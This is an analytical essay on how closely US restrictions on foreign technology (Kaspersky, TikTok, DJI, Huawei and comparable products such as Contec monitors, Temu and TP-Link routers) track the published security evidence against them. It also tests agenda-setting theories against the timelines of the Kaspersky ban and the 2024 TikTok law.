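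Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia saw only data they couldn't tie to a person, and it offered to change its American operations. It already processed threat data from North American users on Swiss servers. The department answered that managers could rewrite internal policies at will and engineers could bypass them. It added that the licence agreement listed device identifiers and location among the data collected. Changes in the United States would not stop staff in Russia from accessing the system.

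The published decision gives no example of anyone using Kaspersky's software to spy. It lists unclassified government information, public sources and the company's own answers as the material reviewed, although the department kept its detailed reply to Kaspersky confidential to protect business information. The scope of the ban is consistent with the reasoning about access, since Kaspersky may still sell Americans purely informational training, consulting and threat reports, which put no code on anyone's computer. Officials who only wanted to punish a Russian company would have had little reason to make that exception.

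The dates also explain most of the last part of Kaspersky's seven-year gap. The Justice Department referred the case to Commerce in August 2021, seven months after the ICTS procedures were written. Commerce did not issue its first subpoena until May 2022, and it finished the case nearly three years after the referral.

### TikTok

The best-known independent test of TikTok is Lin's *TikTok vs Douyin* (2021), published by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. It compared TikTok's Android app with Douyin, ByteDance's version for China. Lin intercepted the data the apps sent from a test phone, then searched the code to find what had produced it. The study found no sign that TikTok collected contact lists, or sent photos, audio, video or location, without the user's permission. The app gathered a lot of information about the device and the user's habits, but no more than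 was normal in the industry.

Lin also had a program search TikTok for terms that another Chinese app, WeChat, censors. TikTok blocked none of them, though Douyin blocked some. The evidence on whether TikTok removed political posts was inconclusive.

TikTok and Douyin share much of their code, and ByteDance's servers can turn some features on or off remotely. Lin worried that the company could use this to activate hidden functions that invade privacy, but couldn't confirm it. The study covered only Android versions of the app obtained in 2019, and Lin said the method would catch overt problems but not every problem. Two earlier analyses, by the French security researcher Baptiste Robert and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, also found no spyware-like behaviour, though the Australian one reported censorship of subjects including protests and Xinjiang.

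TikTok's executives cited the study to governments as if it cleared the company, which annoyed the Citizen Lab's director, Ron Deibert. In *My statement on TikTok's continuing references to Citizen Lab research*, he described the app as a vacuum cleaner for personal data, much like other social media, and pointed out that his researchers could not see what happened to the data after it reached the company's servers.

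In December 2022, it emerged that ByteDance employees had obtained the data of American TikTok users, including two reporters, while trying to find out who was leaking internal documents to journalists (The New York Times, *ByteDance inquiry finds employees obtained data of U.S. TikTok users*, 2022). They used the reporters' IP addresses to try to work out whether the reporters had met TikTok staff, according to Fortune (2022). An outside law firm uncovered this after *Forbes* reported that ByteDance staff planned to track Americans' locations. All four employees involved lost their jobs.

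That is confirmed misuse, and the company admitted it. Analysing the app could not have revealed it, because the app collected the data normally and the abuse took place on the company's side. The company was hunting for leaks, and nobody has shown that the Chinese government asked for the data or received it. The incident proves that staff could reach American users' data and use it against them, which makes the US government's fears more credible without confirming them.

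The government also claimed in court in July 2024 that TikTok staff had used an internal messaging system called Lark to send sensitive data about American users, and that some of it ended up on servers in China where ByteDance employees could read it (Fortune, 2024). The Justice Department accused the company of having tools to collect information on users according to their views on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Casey Blackburn, an intelligence official, stated that ByteDance and TikTok had acted on Chinese demands to censor content outside China (The Washington Times, 2024). The text around that statement is heavily redacted, so readers can't tell what the companies removed or where.

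Judge Ginsburg (2024), who wrote the D.C. Circuit's main opinion upholding the law, noted that the government acknowledged having no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States itself.

### DJI

The most damaging official claim about DJI came from an unnamed source in the drone industry, not from a test. In August 2017 the Los Angeles office of Homeland Security Investigations, a federal law enforcement agency, relied on that source for a bulletin stating with "moderate confidence" that DJI was giving the Chinese government data about American infrastructure and police work. DJI called the claim false, and no agency has since published evidence to support it.

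Tests for government and corporate customers were mostly favourable to DJI. In 2019 the Idaho National Laboratory, working for the Department of Homeland Security, examined two models running DJI's "Government Edition" software, which is meant to stop the drone and its app from sending data out. It found no major concerns about data leaking. The Interior Department flew drones with the same software that year and found no leaks, but in October it grounded its fleet of about 800 drones, most of them made in China. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested three models in 2020 for PrecisionHawk, an American drone company, and found some weaknesses but no data going to DJI or to China. A Pentagon analysis that surfaced in 2021 found no malicious code in two Government Edition models and recommended them for government use. The Pentagon said that the release was unauthorised and that it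 still viewed DJI as a potential threat.

In 2020 independent researchers at the French security firm Synacktiv analyzed DJI GO 4, the Android app that many owners used to fly their drones. They found that it could download and install software from DJI's own servers, bypassing Google's app store and its checks. Another firm, GRIMM, repeated the analysis and confirmed the finding. DJI said the feature stopped people from using hacked versions of the app to get round its flight limits, and neither firm showed that DJI had used it for anything else.

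In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA research centre in Germany published *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*. DroneID is a radio signal that DJI drones broadcast so that police and other authorities can identify them. The researchers decoded it and showed that it carried the locations of both drone and pilot without encryption, so anyone with the right receiver could find the pilot. They also found 16 vulnerabilities, some of which let an attacker crash a drone in flight. DJI fixed these before publication. The location broadcast endangers Ukrainian drone pilots, but it is a weak reason to single out DJI in the United States, where federal rules now require most drones to broadcast much the same information.

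The two sets of results are compatible. The clean results came mainly from tests of the government edition of the software, which checked whether data was leaving the drone. Researchers found the flaws in products sold to ordinary customers, where they were looking for anything an attacker could use. DJI's grade is therefore "demonstrated flaw", and the Idaho results offer little reassurance to a police department flying the consumer version.

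### How the grades compare with the restrictions

| Product | Grade of public evidence | What the main restriction relied on | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Demonstrated flaw (several hundred in British tests) | Ties to the Chinese state | 5, for subsidised carriers |
| Kaspersky | Demonstrated flaw (minor) | Russian law and the software's deep access | 4 |
| TikTok | Confirmed misuse, by its own staff | Chinese law and the amount of data collected | 4, not enforced |
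| DJI | Demonstrated flaw | What foreign-made drones could do | 3 |

Test results don't explain why some of these products were restricted more heavily than others. Three products received the same grade but faced three different levels of restriction, while TikTok, which had the strongest evidence against it, stayed in the app stores. Ranking the products by the severity of their flaws would match Huawei's place at the top, but it would also put DJI above Kaspersky, which doesn't match the restrictions they faced.

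The timing of the restrictions doesn't match the test results either. American officials warned against Huawei six years before the British testers reported anything really alarming, and they tightened the rules on DJI while government tests were mostly favourable. Officials may have been right to look past the tests, but that would mean the tests didn't cause the restrictions.

Exposure explains the severity of the restrictions better than the test results do. Huawei's equipment carries the traffic of whole networks, and it is the only one of the four that officials ordered private companies to remove. Kaspersky's software can read a whole computer, and officials cut off its updates. DJI's drones capture less, and owners may keep flying them. TikTok fits less well, since the app has far less access to a device than an antivirus program but faced an equally severe legal restriction. Its far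 larger number of users could explain this, but with only four cases, almost any order can be justified by adjusting how much weight access and reach get. The scope of individual measures is better evidence that exposure mattered. The Kaspersky ban exempts services that don't touch a computer, and the FCC's 2026 proposal on older DJI models singles out those with thermal cameras and laser scanners.

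### Whether the real evidence is secret

Officials often reply that the public has seen only the weaker part of the evidence, and they have a point. The House committee had a classified annex, and large parts of the government's TikTok brief were redacted, as MediaPost's *DOJ Argues TikTok Threatens National Security* describes. Someone who has read only the public material can't be sure that the rest contains no stronger evidence.

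But several of the decisions didn't depend on secret evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law without looking at the classified evidence, and Commerce banned Kaspersky on what it described as unclassified information. On TikTok, people with access to the secret file and every reason to make the strongest case still made the admission that Ginsburg recorded, which is better evidence than a redacted passage.

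Kaspersky is the hardest case for the argument that proof exists but is secret. If American officials had proof by 2017 that Russian spies were searching computers through Kaspersky's software, they would presumably not have taken until 2024 to protect private customers, unless they thought private computers mattered much less than federal ones.

Britain offers a partial check on whether officials held undisclosed evidence, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency. The oversight board said it needed no confidential annex in 2020 or 2021, so its published reports contained its full analysis. This shows that the testers hid no technical findings. GCHQ may still have known other things, since it was unlikely to share secret intelligence about Huawei with a board that included a Huawei executive.

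### Structural access and the hostile update

Supporters of the restrictions make a stronger case when they accept that the tests found little but argue that this hardly matters, because a manufacturer can change its software after testing, including on its government's orders.

In 2012, when Huawei and ZTE offered to pay for independent testing in the United States, Rogers and Ruppersberger argued that an evaluation usually covers one model in one configuration, while products change faster than anyone can evaluate them. They thought that finding every serious flaw in a complex product was extremely difficult, and that finding flaws planted by a clever insider was virtually impossible. They also doubted that evaluators paid by a manufacturer would be rigorous.

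The later tests support much of this. For years, British staff who had Huawei's source code could not show that it matched the software running in the networks. Lin found settings in TikTok that the company could change from its servers. Synacktiv found that DJI could install new software without Google seeing it. The journalists' data showed that a company can misuse a product without changing it.

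The Justice Department gave a reason not to be reassured by the lack of confirmed misuse. It told the court in the TikTok case that China's strategy involves "developing and pre-positioning assets that it can deploy at opportune moments", as quoted in XM's *US DOJ asks court to reject TikTok challenge to crackdown law*. On this view, a patient adversary would want a product to show no misuse until it was needed. The weakness of this argument is that no evidence could count against it, since a harmless product and one held in reserve look the same.

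Even so, a clean test can't show that a product is safe if its maker controls its updates. The risk varies between such products, because the harm a hostile update could do depends on what the product can already reach and whether users can refuse the update. A drone that saves its footage to a memory card and never connects to the internet gives a hostile manufacturer few chances to do harm. Antivirus software needs constant updates, so its users have to accept whatever the maker sends.

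By this argument, only a clean break will do, because moving data to Texas or Switzerland doesn't help if engineers in Beijing or Moscow can still log in or write the code. It is disputed whether the TikTok deal achieved one. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), lawyers challenging the deal allege that ByteDance and the American business still have a deep "operational relationship" that lets ByteDance take users' data. They want to add to the case a former TikTok employee who says he has detailed knowledge of it. The lawyers' original clients invested in TikTok's competitors, and the claims remain allegations. If they are true, the sale left in place the access that Congress passed the law to remove.

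Structural access explains officials' choice of these four products no better than Chinese law does, because most Chinese doorbell cameras and cars also receive updates over the internet. American companies can also send a hostile update unintentionally, as the software firm SolarWinds did in 2020 after Russian hackers got into its systems. Applied consistently, the argument would justify restricting many products that officials had left alone.

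## Comparable technologies that were left alone

Almost every connected product has some flaw that sounds alarming, so it is easy to pick misleading comparisons. Products included here had to meet three conditions. The maker had to be controlled by a foreign adversary, or American officials had to believe it was. Many Americans had to use the product or depend on it. And it had to have a published security finding at least as serious as those for a banned product. The minimum was therefore "demonstrated flaw", the grade that Huawei, Kaspersky and DJI all got.

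Two obvious candidates, Chinese cellular modules and the Chinese shopping app Pinduoduo, are poor comparisons for the banned products. Chinese companies make a large share of the world's cellular modules, the small parts that connect cars and electricity meters to phone networks, but the public case against these modules rests mostly on who makes them. Pinduoduo has worse technical findings against it than any of the banned products, but few Americans use it. It is still relevant because its owner also runs Temu, which many Americans use.

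The third test catches only products that somebody has examined and written about, so it gives no estimate of how many equally bad products nobody has examined.

### The Contec patient monitor

The CMS8000, made by the Chinese company Contec, is a bedside hospital monitor that displays a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and breathing. In January 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, reported in *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* that all three versions of the monitor's software it tested contained a fixed internet address belonging to a university. A function in the software connects to a shared folder at that address and copies its contents onto the monitor, overwriting existing files. It doesn't check where the files came from or record what it replaced, so whoever ran a server at that address could take over the monitor.

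The monitor also tries to send patient data to the same address when it starts up. CISA staff tested this on a simulated network with an invented patient, and the data began streaming as soon as they attached the sensors. Contec had sent the agency two attempted fixes late in 2024, but both still contained the backdoor code. CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* rates the severity of the flaws at 9.3 out of 10 and warns that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once.

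*Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, by the security firm Claroty, concludes that Contec designed the monitor badly rather than hiding a backdoor in it. Claroty's researchers bought a monitor and took out its memory chip. They could start the update function only by pressing a button on the monitor while it booted. They also point out that Contec's manual prints the address the monitor connects to and tells hospitals to assign it to their own central server. Bad design is the more convincing explanation, since a spy would be unlikely to publish the address of a secret server. The design is still dangerous, because the address is a public one, and a hospital that sets up its network differently may send patient data out to the internet. Claroty had demonstrated working attacks at a conference in 2022, including one that faked a patient's vital signs.

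The federal government responded with advice. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) told hospitals to stop using monitors that relied on remote monitoring and to disconnect the rest from the network. The agency knew of no related injuries or security incidents. In July 2025 it announced a patch from Contec that removes all networking from the monitor. A few weeks earlier, the Florida Attorney General (2025) had taken legal action against Contec under the state's deceptive trade law. In August 2026, according to IANS's *US Senator calls for ban on federal healthcare funds* (2026), Senator Rick Scott was still asking Congress to stop hospitals from buying Chinese devices with federal money. The Commerce Department had opened an investigation into medical imports, but its purpose was to decide on tariffs or quotas.

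CISA showed that a hospital monitor would accept software from a third party's server, and the FDA worked with the manufacturer on a patch. Synacktiv showed that DJI's Android app could install software from the company's servers, and new DJI models can no longer get approval. The difference is probably because the FDA treats a flaw in a medical device as a defect for the maker to correct, whoever the maker is. Offline use is a less likely explanation. Unplugging the monitor from the network removes most of the risk and nurses can still read it, but pilots can keep a drone offline too.

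### Pinduoduo and Temu

Google suspended Pinduoduo from its app store in March 2023 after finding malware in versions of the app distributed elsewhere, according to Caixin's *Google Suspends Pinduoduo After Finding Malware in App Versions* (2023). Kaspersky gave one of the first public explanations of the malicious code, according to Caixin's *Pinduoduo App Malware Detailed by Cybersecurity Researchers* (2023). Washington banned Kaspersky's own software about fifteen months later. Before Google disclosed the Android flaw involved, the app had been exploiting it to download more code and run it with special privileges. Krebs on Security (2023) quoted an analyst at the security firm Lookout who called this very sophisticated for malware in an app.

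Gan, Xiong and Liu took Pinduoduo's shopping app to several security teams for their CNN investigation, *I've never seen anything like this*, and three of the teams analysed it in depth. One researcher counted about 50 Android vulnerabilities that the app exploited, which gave it access to users' contacts, photos, locations and private chats. It could also track what people did in competitors' shopping apps and stop them from uninstalling it. A Pinduoduo employee told CNN that the company had set up a team of about 100 people in 2020 to find and exploit such flaws, and had first targeted users in small towns and rural areas to avoid being caught. Pinduoduo denied that the app was malicious. CNN found no evidence that it had given data to the Chinese government, and the motive seems to have been to increase sales.

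The company removed the exploits in March 2023 and disbanded the team that built them. Most of the team went to work for Temu, according to the same employee. Their move is suspicious, but it doesn't prove anything about Temu's code, and CNN's experts had not implicated Temu.

The Arkansas Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024) calls the shopping app Temu "dangerous malware" that secretly gives itself access to almost everything on a user's phone. Temu replied that the suit relied on misinformation from a short-seller, an investor who profits when a company's share price falls. Arizona sued in December 2025 after its own forensic review. *Arizona becomes latest state to sue Temu* (Govindarao, 2025) reports that the state's investigators found code that experts recognise as spyware, along with large amounts of previously banned code from Pinduoduo. Temu denied the allegations, which Arizona's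 attorney general called worse than those against TikTok. The review carries less weight than the independent tests of DJI or TikTok because prosecutors hire experts to help them win, but it is far more specific than a worry about Chinese law.

Texas barred state employees from using Temu on official devices in January 2026 and sued the company a month later. Dallas Express' *Paxton Sues Temu* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Ken Paxton, calling the app "Chinese Communist spyware disguised as a shopping app". He settled eight months later for $3 million, as Rains (2026) reports in *Temu agrees to new data security, product safety standards*. Temu must store data in the United States and submit its app to annual audits, with penalties of up to $8 million, according to WBAP's *Texas Forces Temu To Rewrite Data, Product Safety Rules* (2026). Godoy and Shepardson's *Chinese online retailer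 Temu agrees to data privacy curbs in Texas lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company also agreed to terms unrelated to spying, including yearly safety tests for dangerous chemicals in the goods it sells.

The data terms in Paxton's settlement with Temu are roughly what TikTok had offered the federal government without success. If officials were right about TikTok, the settlement leaves Temu's owner with much the same access to data as before. It is hard to see why TikTok needed a new owner if these terms are good enough for Temu.

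Congress has not passed a law about the shopping app Temu. The 2024 TikTok law can apply to other apps, but only those where people share content with each other, and it exempts apps meant mainly for product reviews. It probably doesn't cover Temu. The Commerce Department's powers over foreign information and communications technology and services (ICTS) have no such limit, but the department has not used them on Temu.

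### TP-Link routers

TP-Link comes closest to testing whether published flaws lead to restrictions, because its routers have many flaws, as do other companies' routers. In October 2024 Microsoft reported that Chinese hackers were guessing passwords through a network of thousands of hijacked home and office routers, most of them made by TP-Link. The report shows that outsiders took over the routers, not that the company helped them. According to AppleInsider, a technology site that plainly dislikes the restrictions, security experts say that TP-Link's routers have no more vulnerabilities than its competitors' and that the company patches them promptly.

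The official concern was who controls TP-Link Systems. The company is based in the United States and says it is separate from the Chinese company of the same name. According to the Florida Attorney General, whose office opened its own investigation, the Commerce officials who proposed a ban were not convinced and also cited the sensitive American data the company handles. The administration shelved the federal proposal during trade talks with Beijing.

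In August 2024, the leaders of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate TP-Link. The FCC listed foreign-made routers nineteen months later, so TP-Link counts as a case of delayed action. But the listing covers the whole category, including routers with spotless records, so it doesn't show that the FCC acted because of TP-Link's flaws.

### Cranes, inverters and Huawei's chips

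*Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell, 2025) reports that the Chinese company ZPMC made 80% of the cranes at American cargo ports. In March 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Pentagon officials feared the cranes could track military cargo. A year later, House investigators said that some cranes carried cellular modems that the ports had no record of ordering. Nobody published evidence that the modems had sent anything improper, and manufacturers often use them for maintenance. In February 2024, before the House investigators' statement, the Coast Guard had ordered ports with Chinese cranes to take security measures. Harrell counts new Chinese cranes among the technologies restricted that year over possible espionage.

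The public evidence against solar inverters is stronger than the evidence against DJI. In March 2025 the security firm Forescout published 46 vulnerabilities in equipment and services from two Chinese inverter makers and a German one. Two months later Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. According to the same report, somebody in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which set off a dispute between two suppliers. The public record on DJI contains nothing as close to a foreign supplier switching off equipment that Americans were using. The FCC listed foreign-made inverters in July 2026.

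In the last case, the restricted technology and the technology left alone came from the same company. Huawei has been on the Covered List since March 2021, but the FCC's rules still let other companies build its chips into otherwise legal devices. The FCC voted to close this gap in July 2026 (CNA, 2026, *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms*). The new rules took effect on 13 October. The first products the FCC blocked under them were a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*).

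| Case | Strongest public finding | American reach | Highest restriction by December 2026 | From warning to restriction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contec monitor | Demonstrated flaw; intent disputed | Hospitals, clinics and homes; number unknown | 1, federal warning | None, 22 months after CISA's warning | Not restricted |
| Temu | Spyware, according to state investigators; Temu denies it | Among the most downloaded apps | 2, Texas state devices | No national restriction, 29 months after the Arkansas suit | Not restricted nationally |
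| TP-Link routers | Demonstrated flaws, similar to rivals' | An estimated half of the home and small-business market | 3, nationwide | 19 months | Delayed |
| Port cranes | Unexplained modems | 80% of cargo cranes | Security orders to ports and limits on new cranes | About 1 year | Restricted early |
| Solar inverters | Demonstrated flaws | Homes and solar farms | 3, nationwide | 16 months | Delayed |
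| Huawei chips in other brands | None specific to the chips | Unknown | 3, nationwide | More than 5 years after Huawei's listing | Delayed |

It took about five years to ban Huawei, seven to ban Kaspersky for private customers and eight to ban DJI. By that standard it is still early for Contec and Temu, and calling them ignored in December 2026 may prove wrong. Restrictions on routers and inverters came much faster, probably because by 2026 the FCC had a working list and had begun applying it to whole categories. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) traces that shift from naming risky suppliers to restricting entire types of foreign technology. On paper the entries apply to any foreign country, though according to *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, China is widely understood to be the target.

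### Breaches of American products

Some of the most damaging Chinese intrusions on record went through American products. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Corrigan, 2024) gives the example of a 2023 breach in which Chinese hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft Outlook to get into email accounts at the State and Commerce departments and dozens of other organisations. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department banned Kaspersky a year later, was one of the victims. A federal review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and needed to overhaul its security culture, but the government kept buying from the company.

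Routers from the American companies Cisco and Netgear are an even closer comparison with TP-Link's. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had cleaned up hundreds of hijacked routers in the United States, which the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had used to hide its attacks on infrastructure. Most were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates.

Buying from a trusted country doesn't remove exposure, because much of it comes from what the product does. Someone who breaks into a program that handles a department's email may be able to read that email, whichever country the program comes from. A trusted supplier may also rely on people in less trusted places. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems, supervised by American escorts who often lacked the skill to follow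 their work. Microsoft then said it would stop.

A good reply is that a flaw is different from a maker that has to obey a hostile state. Harrell gives several reasons why Chinese companies add risk beyond ordinary hacking. A company that already holds data on millions of Americans can hand it over without anyone hacking it. Chinese rules from 2021 also require companies to report a vulnerability to a government ministry within 48 hours of discovering it, almost certainly before customers get a patch, so the same bug is worse in a Chinese product. Control of updates adds a larger danger. In July 2024 the American security firm CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that caused an estimated $5 billion to $10 billion in damage, and a deliberate one could do more.

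But Harrell also notes that a public list of major cyber incidents since 2006, kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, appears to include no case in which Beijing clearly relied on a big international Chinese technology company. Like the Justice Department in the TikTok case, he suggests that Beijing may be holding back. He adds that one exposed case could shut Chinese companies out of foreign markets. The pattern probably also reflects which products are in use. American government offices run on Microsoft and hardly any run on Huawei, so most break-ins are bound to go through American products.

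The breaches show that banning Chinese products leaves a lot of exposure in place, and that a serious breach is not enough to get a product restricted when its maker is American. They don't show that Chinese products are as safe as American ones. The reply explains why Washington treats Microsoft and Huawei differently, but not why it treats TikTok and Temu differently, because the same Chinese laws apply to both.

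### How well exposure predicts restrictions

Exposure predicts fairly well which products worry officials. Every product in the table has drawn a warning, a lawsuit or a restriction, and the cranes, whose failure could halt a port, got attention quickly. Exposure is a much worse predictor of how far restrictions go. TP-Link's new models can't get approval, although its flaws are typical of its industry. The monitor that would accept files from a stranger's server got a patch.

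The most important comparison is between Temu and TikTok. Both are Chinese-owned phone apps with enormous American audiences, and the findings against Temu's code, if true, are worse than anything researchers found in TikTok's. The comparison is imperfect because TikTok also chooses what people watch, and officials feared propaganda as well as spying. But the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law on the data risk alone, and a shopping app collects its customers' names, home addresses and purchases.

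The Huawei chips are a weaker example of a comparable technology. A dashboard camera's manufacturer normally writes its updates, so HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, has less control over the camera than Huawei has over its own network equipment. Some delay was therefore reasonable, but five years is harder to justify, given that the FCC now calls these products potential spyware.

Contec's monitors and DJI's drones are less closely comparable. Nobody has published how many of the monitors are in use, different agencies handled the two companies, and a drone can film a military base. Corrigan points out that a compromised device on a military base poses a different risk from the same device in a rural elementary school. A single exposure score for each product doesn't reflect that difference, so small differences between products' scores mean little.

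Three comparisons can't support any conclusion. Pinduoduo never had enough American users to force a decision. The public evidence against the cranes is thin, and they were not left alone. Microsoft and Huawei differ in the respect officials say matters most, so comparing them can't show whether officials treat similar foreign products alike.

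## News events and public attention

TikTok was in the headlines for years before Congress acted against it, while few people outside hospitals heard of Contec's patient monitors. If public attention determines which risks governments act on, this difference could matter more than anything testers found. Three theories describe how attention leads to action, and they differ on what happens first.

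### What the theories predict

The political scientist John Kingdon studied American health and transport policy in the 1970s and 80s. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* explains his model, in which three "streams" have to meet before a "policy window" opens: problems that people worry about, proposals that specialists have already worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon built on an older "garbage can" model of organisations, in which solutions can exist before the problems they end up solving. His model predicts fast action when a suitable moment arrives and somebody has a proposal ready. Without a ready proposal, even a shocking event should lead to very little.

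The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the events that draw attention to a problem. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, describes "focusing events" as sudden, rare and harmful. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less effect, because the damage was hard to see and the two sides already held firm positions. On this theory, officials act after an event, and most decisively when the damage is visible.

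*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) builds on the psychological finding that people think something is more likely when examples come easily to mind. Talk about a risk makes examples easier to recall, which makes the risk seem more plausible and leads to more talk. Some people join in because they assume others know better, and some do so to avoid social disapproval. A striking event usually sets off this cascade, though activists or officials may try to start one on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein add that such campaigns can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Their theory predicts that public alarm builds first and officials then respond.

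The best way to test these predictions would be to track attention month by month. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) does this for nine social issues, using counts of news articles and Google searches, and treats a month well above the trend as a peak. The published evidence on foreign technology is patchier, with some search and television data from 2023 and a good series of polls on TikTok. For everything else, only the dates of events and decisions are available, which can show what came first but not how much attention there was.

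### Kaspersky and the Russian election story

Russian interference in the 2016 election was one of the biggest stories in American news by January 2017, when the intelligence agencies published their findings. In May, six intelligence chiefs told a Senate hearing that they would not be comfortable with Kaspersky software on their computers. In July, the government's purchasing agency removed Kaspersky from two lists of approved suppliers. The Department of Homeland Security ordered Kaspersky software off federal computers on 13 September, as Pullen (2017) reported in *Trump Administration Bans Federal Agencies From Using Russian-Owned Kaspersky Software*.

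Attention to Russia therefore came well before the order, but much of the attention to Kaspersky came after it. The newspaper reports about Russian hackers using its software appeared in October. A U.S. House committee held its hearings on 25 October and 14 November. According to its transcript, *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity*, the November hearing was meant to check how agencies were carrying out the order. Officials may also have been acting on the reported Israeli tip, which the public didn't yet know about.

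News coverage can also contribute more directly, by becoming part of the official case against a product. In its December 2017 complaint against the government, Kaspersky argued that the department's "principal and overwhelming source" of evidence was uncorroborated news reports. The company had an interest in belittling the evidence, but its claim is plausible, because officials who want to keep their intelligence secret need something they can publish, and newspaper articles are easy to cite.

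The election story can't explain the nationwide ban on Kaspersky in 2024. The Commerce Department issued its first subpoena three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, apparently in response to the invasion. But the ban came two years later, when Kaspersky had long since stopped being major news.

### The balloon

On 2 February 2023 the Pentagon disclosed that a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon was drifting over the United States, and two days later a fighter jet shot it down off South Carolina. Defence officials then said that several other such balloons had entered American airspace in earlier years, according to the liberal watchdog Media Matters' *Fox spins reporting that Chinese surveillance balloons flew over the U.S.* Those flights had caused no alarm because the public had not known about them.

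Politicians immediately connected the balloon to TikTok. Representative Mario Díaz-Balart called the app "basically a Chinese Communist Party balloon in everybody's home", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Fox Business' *Chinese spy flight controversy acting as catalyst for Congress* reported that the controversy could push Congress to ban TikTok nationwide.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *TikTok CEO to Testify at Energy and Commerce Committee* announced the March hearing before news of the balloon broke, so the balloon did not prompt it. SowetanLIVE's *TikTok's CEO to testify before Congress in March* (2023), dated 30 January, reported that another House committee planned to vote in February on a bill to block the app. President Biden had signed a ban on TikTok on federal devices a month earlier. CBS News wrote that March that the balloon had heightened calls for action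 that were already growing. This fits Kingdon's finding, summarised in a course paper on MIT OpenCourseWare, that powerful symbols mostly reinforce concerns people already have.

The search data also show public interest following official action. ShinyShiny's *Searches for ‘Tik Tok banned’ up 488%, according to Google Trends* (2023) reports that searches for "is TikTok banned?" rose almost sixfold in a month, after governments had started removing the app from official phones. The increase is weak evidence without a starting number. Interest in the balloon didn't last. The GDELT Project's *UFOs & Chinese Balloons On TV News*, which tracks mentions on American news channels, shows a surge and a brief rebound before coverage faded on all three channels.

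Congress passed no TikTok law in 2023. The main bill, the RESTRICT Act, had 26 co-sponsors in the Senate but stalled over complaints that it gave the executive branch too much discretion. According to The Dispatch's *How a Bipartisan Group Overcame the Odds*, Michael Sobolik, who worked with supporters of the later law, said that "the energy to do anything about TikTok died" with the bill. Birkland's theory can explain why no law passed, since the balloon hurt nobody. Kingdon's explains it better, because public concern and political will were both present but there was no bill that could pass.

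A much stronger event led India to ban TikTok. In June 2020, Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops, and two weeks later the government banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. *TikTok Politics* (Mishra, Yan and Schroeder) describes the ban as part of a tit-for-tat between the two countries. TikTok had roughly 200 million users in India, more than it has in the United States today. The government could also act at once because it already had the legal power to block apps.

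### Gaza and the 2024 law

Work on the law that finally passed began in March 2023, the month of the hearing. According to a New York Times account that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise's office republished as *ICYMI* (2024), Scalise met Cathy McMorris Rodgers, chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, to discuss a new bill. By August they had decided to send it through the House committee on China, led by the Republican Mike Gallagher and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi.

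Hamas attacked Israel two months later, on 7 October. Gallagher and other lawmakers accused TikTok of deliberately promoting pro-Palestinian videos, and Krishnamoorthi later said the conflict had made his colleagues more eager for regulation. Sobolik told The Dispatch it had "set a fire under a lot of members". Senator Chris Murphy, who had been reluctant to ban the app, said the content had changed his mind.

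The evidence that TikTok was manipulating its feed was thin. The Dispatch cites a study that found only 16 pro-Israel posts on TikTok for every 100 on Instagram, but the two apps have different users, which could explain the gap without any interference. The dispute won votes in 2024 for a bill already in the works. It may well have decided whether the bill passed, though there is no way to test this.

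The sponsors' secrecy is hard to reconcile with a cascade. People trying to start one would publicize their warnings as much as possible, but Scalise's group kept the bill quiet for almost a year so that TikTok's lobbyists would not hear of it. Fewer than 20 key people were involved in November, when the group brought in the Justice Department to help the text survive a free speech challenge.

Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi announced the bill on 5 March 2024 with the support of about 50 members. Within two days TikTok sent users a notification urging them to "Stop a TikTok shutdown", with a link for calling their representatives. Fortune (2024) warned that the campaign might do more harm than good. Some offices received up to 20 calls a minute, according to Sherwood News' *The threat of a TikTok ban is driving Americans to Duolingo*, and others switched off their phones. One Republican aide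 told The Dispatch that some callers were as young as six or seven, and a few people threatened to harm themselves or members of Congress.

The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 on 7 March. The House passed it 352 to 65 on 13 March, eight days after its introduction. Aides called this the "thunder run", and one told The Dispatch that the speed was meant to use the momentum before it faded.

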